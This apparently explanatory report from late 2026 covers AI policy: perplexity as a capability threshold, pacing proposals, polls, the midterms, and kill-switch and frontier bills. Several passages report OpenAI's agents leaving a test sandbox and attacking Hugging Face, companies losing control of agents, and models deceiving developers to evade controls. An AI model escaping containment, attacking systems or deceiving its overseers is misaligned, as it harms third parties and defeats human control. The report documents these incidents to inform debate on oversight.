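Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. Suppose a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

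OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, for which a perfect score is 0. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores at which new abilities appeared. The third column converts these scores into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Probability of the correct token | What appeared |
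|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| 0.76 | A recent model | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | About 50% | Unknown |

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the essay that introduced the idea on 22 November, argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Progress on prediction should therefore give the earliest sign of new abilities. Pachocki gives an example from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, answers started arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks AI research could see a similar run of results as soon as 2027.

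#### Its limits

Pachocki is frank about the weaknesses of the measure. Mint's *Explained* quotes four of them.

- Developers test on different data and train on different mixtures, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
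- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence.

The third weakness, and the most serious for a safety limit, is that perplexity can change little while capabilities grow a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they were released almost three years apart. Yet METR's time horizon grew about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's perplexity would have stopped hardly any of this growth. If perplexity became the legal limit, developers would also have a reason to keep it constant and focus on later training.

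Comparison between companies may be easier to fix. A common test text, kept secret so that nobody could train on it, would remove one difference. Models also split text into tokens in different ways, and dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove much of that difference. For now, OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code that they haven't seen in training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. No other developer could use that sample unless OpenAI shared it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief has said different developers' scores are not directly comparable.

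Perplexity also isn't enough to apply OpenAI's first principle, because it measures how well a model predicts code, not how much smarter the model is than a person. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless calls it a natural measure to track and limit. It would work best as one of several alarms, with an unusually large drop making the developer pause training and test the model.

### The two plans compared

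| | Amodei's proposed law | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training, using or releasing a frontier model; a significant gain in capability starts the wait | Reaching a capability threshold, based on perplexity and other evaluations |
| Limit | 60 to 90 days before a new model may improve later ones; no training or deployment without safeguards to match its capability | No progress past a threshold without sufficient safeguards; an evolving limit on superintelligence relative to people |
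| Enforcer | Government authorities, helped by licensed testers and embedded evaluators | None named; Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits and check one another's claims |
| Role of government | Sets the rules, can block a model and extend the wait | None stated |

The plans overlap in requiring stronger safeguards at higher levels of capability, but otherwise they would affect different patterns of development. A 90-day wait would barely slow a developer that made one enormous leap every two years, but that leap could cross a threshold. A developer that made many small improvements very quickly would be slowed by the wait before it reached a threshold. A law could include both a waiting period and thresholds.

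OpenAI's plan needs somebody to set the thresholds and decide when a developer has met the conditions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested an international body for a related job, with inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body could set one standard for American and Chinese developers, which Amodei's law could not. Its inspectors would have a harder task than those who count nuclear material, because copying a model's parameters removes nothing from the original. They would probably have to track chips, and each government would have to let them in.

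### Critics who want less, and critics who want a halt

Mark Zuckerberg responded to the September plan by telling developers to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. This avoids the danger of a powerful regulator, but it also leaves each company to decide when its safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did before the July attack. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, argued that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic.

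Olle Häggström, who writes the newsletter Crunch Time for Humanity, wants AI companies to stop, even if they have to do so alone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. One 14-day wait per generation would add up to 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to 360 to 540, much nearer to his year or two. But Häggström's sum assumes that nothing advances during the waits, which he calls optimistic.

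Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Whether one company's wait would delay a disaster depends on how close its rivals are, and Amodei thinks they are very close. Häggström writes that he would normally be grateful for three extra months of life, but adds that Amodei could also abandon the project.

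## What the public thinks

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to keep it under control, but few choose a candidate based on this issue.

Polls about AI measure three things: how much AI worries people (concern), whether they want the government to act (support for regulation), and how high AI ranks among the issues that decide their vote (salience). A politician can safely ignore a policy that 80% of voters want if almost none of them would change their vote over it.

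### Slowing down is popular, stopping is not

On 8 October 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) published a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the speed was "about right", and 8% said it was "too slow". About eight in ten said government action to keep AI under human control was extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Republicans were less worried about speed than Democrats, but about half of Republicans said "too fast".

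CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, a few days after Amodei's call for pacing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that people preferred to slow it down, which is closer to Amodei's position than to MIRI's. But this gives legislators little guidance about how much to slow down, since someone who chose that answer could have had a 14-day wait or a ten-year one in mind.

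Many Americans wanted to slow AI down long before the events of 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a 2023 poll of 1,001 people in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The poll was conducted for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger safeguards.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In a 25-country survey that the Pew Research Center published in October 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The median across the countries was 34%, and South Korea was at 16%.

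### Before and after the summer's incidents

The attack on Hugging Face and the September resignations don't seem to have changed opinion much about how fast AI is advancing. In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%.

However, the two polls offered different answer options. Pew's respondents could say "not sure", and 16% did, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. Excluding the unsure respondents raises Pew's 63% to 75% (63/84), so concern about speed may even have fallen. People with no firm view may also have told AP-NORC "about right" because it sounded like the neutral answer. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll found 71% saying "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too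 fast, poll finds* (2026). With gaps this large between pollsters, a modest change over the summer would be hard to see.

A better test is for one pollster to ask the same question twice. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this, surveying about 1,300 adults each time, but the second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that the attacking agents were its own.

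AP-NORC found in September that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% when it asked the same question a year earlier (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). The question did not cover agents escaping their sandboxes.

### How the wording changes the answer

Two polls show that support for developing AI faster than China depends heavily on what the pollster asks people to give up. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Yet in the CBS poll nine months later, most people said the United States must develop AI faster than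 China does.

The wording of the questions explains the difference between the polls better than any small shift in opinion between them. Fox made people choose between caution and winning, while CBS let them have both. Few people say they oppose being careful, so the Fox wording probably exaggerates how willing voters are to fall behind. The CBS wording doesn't show what they would choose if they couldn't have both, which is the choice that opponents of a slowdown say America faces.

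### Which harms people put first

When AP-NORC asked what the government should prioritise in AI policy, keeping AI under human control and protecting workers tied for first, with about eight in ten respondents calling each highly important. Most also called economic growth and limiting environmental harm highly important. Roughly half said the same of innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

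People may rank these goals for the government differently from their own fears. A truck driver quoted in the AP-NORC coverage brought up the *Terminator* films, but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In March, seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Most people in the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use AI to do harm. Data centres come up more often in local politics than in lists of what people fear from AI itself.

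### The public and the experts

Surveys that ask the public and AI experts the same questions find that the public is much less optimistic. In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, mostly people who had written or presented work for AI conferences, what they expected over the next 20 years. Only 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the country, compared with 56% of the experts. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, by 64% to 39%.

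The gap between the public and the experts disappears on regulation. In both groups, between 56% and 58% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far. The groups also agreed about misinformation, with 66% of the public and 70% of the experts highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. They differed on job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of the experts.

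The experts could be optimistic because they know the technology better, or because they earn their living from AI. They also answered before GPT-5 and the incidents of 2026, so the gap may be smaller now.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked what worried them.

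In experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the argument that warnings of catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. But participants read only a few headlines, and months of news might affect people differently. The experiments also didn't test legislators.

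### Trust in companies and politicians

People who want AI to slow down don't much trust anyone to slow it down. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of respondents said AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use to "give themselves more power", and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so most people's view of the companies is mixed.

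Few people trust AI companies on safety. In a December 2025 poll for Demand Progress, which campaigns against Big Tech, 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted them to "adequately prioritize safety" (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 2025). Demand Progress has an interest in such a result, but CBS also found in September that people tended not to think the companies would manage AI responsibly on their own.

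People trust politicians on AI little more than they trust the industry. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue. When Fox asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry's lead is within the margin of error, but it is surprising that an industry so few people trust did as well as Congress. The result suggests that many voters doubt that politicians understand AI.

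More people are using AI despite this distrust. About 72% of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

### Protests

Few people have joined street protests over advanced AI. In June 2025, about 60 people joined a PauseAI protest outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking its promises on safety testing. That September, a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

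Protest turnout measures commitment and organisation. It is almost no guide to how many people agree with the protesters, because most people who answer "too fast" in a poll would never spend an afternoon protesting. A campaign with 60 people on the street can't threaten a politician with many lost votes, even if most of the country shares its concern.

Data centres are easier to organise against. A proposed data centre has an address, neighbours and a planning vote, none of which superintelligence has.

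### How much AI matters to voters

Estimates of AI's salience in 2026 run from less than 1% of voters to more than half, depending on the question.

| Poll | When | What voters said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | October | AI and data centres are the most important issue in their vote | Under 1% |
| Pew | July | AI is the one issue they most want local candidates to discuss | Under 4% |
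| AP-NORC | October | New AI laws should be a high priority for Congress | About 40% |
| Pew | Published 8 October | AI is very important to their vote | 44% |
| CBS News exit poll | November | AI data centres were a major factor in their vote | Over half |

The two lowest figures come from questions that allowed only one answer. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites the first. The second comes from Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026). Voters answered in their own words, and AI was missing from the report's list of every topic that at least 4% of them named.

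The other questions let voters rate any number of issues as important. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, and the economy ranked first with 84%. AI was very important to 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 34% of those who preferred Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about twice as many voters wanted Congress to prioritise living costs as AI laws.

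Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters in October about 11 issues, and AI and data centres ranked tenth. Climate change ranked last, although 29% called it extremely important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. At least about three in ten must therefore have said the same of AI and data centres, despite their low rank.

### Whether AI affected the midterms

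The strongest evidence that AI influenced votes in November comes from ballot measures. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures limiting the construction of data centres or related facilities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The Cato Institute, which opposes most AI regulation, points out that 21 of the approved measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

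These votes are weak evidence of support for safeguards on frontier models. The researchers who wrote the Talking Points Memo article had surveyed 1,000 adults in August and found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of local life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

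It is harder to tell whether AI helped Democrats win Congress. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, but the survey measured voting intentions months before the election. Some people may also have turned against data centres because they disliked Trump, who strongly supported them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

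Candidates backed by the AI industry often lost. The biggest general-election bet by AI super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns) failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that one such group spent $4.8 million to save Senator Darline Graham in the state, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. But Republicans were losing across the country, with or without AI money. CBS News (2026) attributes the result to the economy and calls the election a referendum on Trump.

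Primaries separate the effect of AI money from the effect of party better than general elections do, because the candidates belong to the same party. The record in primaries is mixed. The industry targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, and its money helped defeat him, while groups on both sides of the regulation debate backed some winners. The two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to figures from The Intercept reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The Intercept says the networks pulled back once they saw how the public felt about AI. If so, the industry itself thought its support could hurt a candidate.

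The New York Times/Siena figure gives a rough idea of how large the effect could have been. If 1% of voters had switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI, the margin would have moved by 2 points. Voters who ranked AI second or third could have added to that. An effect of this size could decide a close House race but could not have overturned an 18-point Republican lead in South Carolina.

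## How the debate reaches lawmakers

A politician who hears that voters worry about AI can give a speech, open an inquiry or introduce a bill. These are forms of policy attention, the time and priority that lawmakers and officials give an issue. Policy attention sometimes leads to legislation, but it does not itself oblige AI companies to do anything. In the United States, attention to frontier AI rose sharply in 2026, but Congress had passed no law restricting frontier models by the November elections.

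An issue can hold attention for years without producing a law. In a column summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton recalls that Congress never passed meaningful regulation during the long argument over social media that followed the 2016 election, and that judges and juries ended up doing most of the regulating.

### Two theories of what lawmakers notice

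The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described three mostly independent streams: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have often spent years refining, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A major change becomes likely when the three meet, in what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so people who have a proposal ready gain an advantage. He called these people policy entrepreneurs and noticed that they often have a favourite solution before they have a problem to attach it to.

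Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes how a "focusing event" can draw attention to a problem. Such an event is sudden and rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in 1989 is a standard example. Proposals already existed, and Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade. It passed a law the year after the spill.

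The attack on Hugging Face fits Birkland's definition fairly well. It did little damage but suggested that a later attack could do much more. If the Hugging Face attack drove policy in 2026, the measures that followed should be new, or at least have moved faster than before.

### Restrictions on new models in early summer

The federal government began restricting frontier models before the attack. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A May draft had allowed 90 days. Some officials had compared the planned system to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the order rules out mandatory licensing. The order followed months of debate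 inside the administration about how much advanced models could speed up cyberattacks, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

Ten days later the government went well beyond a voluntary process when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic abruptly disabled both. On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* also reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman did not object to extensive testing but disliked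 "the government picking the customers".

These were the strongest federal limits on frontier models all year, and they needed no vote in Congress. Nolan (2026) observed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they also came with few published rules. The details of the review process were still confidential on 9 September, when the advocacy group ARI and others asked Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy may protect information about dangerous capabilities, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat competing companies alike.

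### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

The dates don't support that criticism. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website carries the stamp "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)", three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its role. In an article defending the bill, Lieu pointed to the June export order, which he called a "blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". The government had no option between doing nothing and forcing a shutdown with worldwide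 effects.

The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to suspend access to their systems or shut those systems down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take measures up to a full shutdown. The order would stay in force while the company asked the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

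The text has gaps that matter for an attack like the one in July.

- **Testing.** An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July attack began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but does not define other structured testing.
- **Unreleased models.** The bill covers systems that a company makes available to others, and most of the July agents ran on a model that OpenAI had kept internal.
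- **New models.** A company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exempt a model during the year of its release, when it is most likely to be at the frontier.

The secretary could close the second and third gaps, because the bill provides for yearly updates to the definitions of covered companies and technology, but not to the definition of an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also raises the question of whether the bill would apply to an attack that began in internal testing.

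Better definitions would not have been enough in July. A shutdown order is useful only if somebody knows which system to shut down, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until the attack was over. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, fears that companies would meet only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, though he would be in a stronger position because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

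### Sanders's demand for a pause

In a letter of 10 August, Bernie Sanders demanded that Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg keep their promises to stop. According to Common Dreams' *'It Is Not Too Late to Avoid Disaster'*, he cited OpenAI's loss of control over its agents, similar admissions by Anthropic and Meta, and a new study in *Science* in which researchers had used AI to create viruses. He also quoted the head of the CIA, who had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", and mentioned calls for action from scientists at AI companies.

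The letter therefore drew on a new capability, several incidents and insider warnings, and readers cannot tell from it which mattered most to Sanders. Earlier in the year he had already proposed giving the public a direct ownership stake in the largest AI companies, and he was co-leading a bill for a moratorium on data centres. He fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur well, since he already wanted to restrain these companies and the summer's events gave him better arguments.

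Sanders's proposals became more detailed in September. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026), published on 3 September, opens with messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another. That day, he and Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligence. After Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, Sanders wrote, "That's a start, but it's not enough", and urged Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty, as NDTV Profit's *'Hit The Brakes'* (2026) reported. The bill he unveiled later that month would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

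The summary of the ban defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. The ban could therefore apply to a system that only equalled people, which is earlier than the term "superintelligence" suggests. In August, Axios judged that Sanders's efforts were unlikely to become law in that Congress, but expected investigations and subpoenas if Democrats won either chamber.

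### Competing bills and two inquiries

By mid-September members of Congress had at least six proposals for frontier AI, most of them with support from both parties.

| First public | Proposal | Main sponsors or negotiators | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July (draft in June) | FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Licensed outside assessors; power to suspend development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
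| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Companies keep the ability to shut systems down; the government can order it |
| 3 September | Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Permanent ban on developing superintelligence |
| 9 September | Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| By 10 September | Senate safety bill | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Companies must show that they take reasonable precautions |
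| By 16 September | AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Companies must build in a kill switch and decide when to use it |

The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act began earlier, as a draft from early June that would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI rules for three years.

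The Senate bill had the most powerful backers, including the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test products and demand evidence of reasonable precautions, though negotiators had not settled what "reasonable" would mean. They also discussed letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court and stopping states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan.

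On 16 September Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to speed up his bill by asking for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software. He offered a bipartisan study committee, and Kennedy refused because a study could mean more delay. The episode shows only that one senator opposed the bill, although the headline suggests that the Senate rejected it.

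Bills were also running out of time. The House had only the week of 14 September to act before breaking until after the midterms.

Inquiries into AI developers could begin without a majority in Congress. In early September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the FTC had started its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so that disclosure can't have prompted it.

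### Trump's refusal and the voluntary accord

On 14 September Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He said existing powers were adequate for regulating and prosecuting technology companies, which suggested he would not sign a new law. His administration had used such powers in June to take two models off the market, so he may have objected less to government control of AI than to Congress setting the terms.

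He also predicted that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". AI-related shares fell worldwide that day, after the companies' leaders had called for a slowdown, so he may have posted partly to calm investors.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it.

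The accord was compatible with his earlier refusal, since it left the companies to police themselves. It also required little of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both promised earlier that month to let in embedded evaluators. Amodei later described the accord as advocating similar steps across the industry. Its main value was getting companies such as Meta and Nvidia to commit publicly. Lawmakers can now compare the companies' conduct with the accord, but they can also cite it as a reason not to legislate, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

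### What a Democratic Congress can do

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that they had won at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, with some races still undecided. They will control committees, hearings and subpoenas, but will not have enough votes to make law on their own.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the procedure by which a minority can prevent a final vote. With 55 seats, Democrats would need five Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate.

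In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Shakeel Hashim (2026) nevertheless predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, will pass in the first few months of 2027. He doesn't believe that AI decided the election, but he expects the result to determine AI policy. He argues that their defeat will make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, that the AI industry's election spending no longer frightens members of Congress, and that Trump himself might blame his advisers and change course.

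Proposals are most likely to fail at the last step, when they have to become law. After the election Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. It says the measures with the best chance are those that both parties already support, such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports. Supporters of a frontier AI law could also attach it to a bill that Congress must pass every year, such as the defence budget.

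Democrats themselves disagree about what they want.

- Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence on the first day.
- Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports.
- Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person.

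A coalition that includes all three could easily hold hearings but might still fail to agree on a law, so investigations will probably come first. House Democrats who lead committees have already asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request isn't a law, but from January those Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas. WilmerHale also expects lawmakers to question the government's AI testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice, about its independence and staffing.

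### The states legislated first

The first binding American rules for frontier models came from the states, before the warnings and incidents of 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act a year later. The act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects some whistleblowers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to follow written safety protocols and report serious incidents.

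The California act has a gap similar to the one in the Kill Switch Act. It covers a developer's loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July attack qualified.

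Illinois also legislated early, passing a law in 2024 that forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. The law took effect in January 2026. Counts of state AI laws often group such rules with frontier safety laws, although a company could comply with the Illinois law while training a dangerous model.

The most important federal decision for these states may be whether Congress overrides their laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws where they protect people more than federal rules would, but no new bill text had followed a week later. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. The administration has also pursued the issue in court by joining xAI's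 lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury, a law firm.

### Europe's hard case

In the middle of the summer's incidents, the European Union tightened one part of its AI rules and loosened another within a week. This is hard to explain with any theory in which alarming events lead to stricter laws.

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. The rules had already applied for a year. Companies that provide the most capable models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

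A separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the AI Act's duties for some high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and for others by 12 months, to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Most are far from the frontier, so the delay doesn't show that European lawmakers care less about rogue agents.

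Neither change was a response to the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators had set the August date in 2024, and the Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Binding powers can thus arrive on a schedule unrelated to the news. Kingdon's account explains this better than the idea that alarm leads directly to law, because Europe's policy window for frontier models had opened during the negotiations of 2022 and 2023.

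### The Security Council and the channel with China

Company executives Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026). The briefing was a clear sign of attention from the body responsible for international peace. But a briefing creates no duties, and any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a binding resolution.

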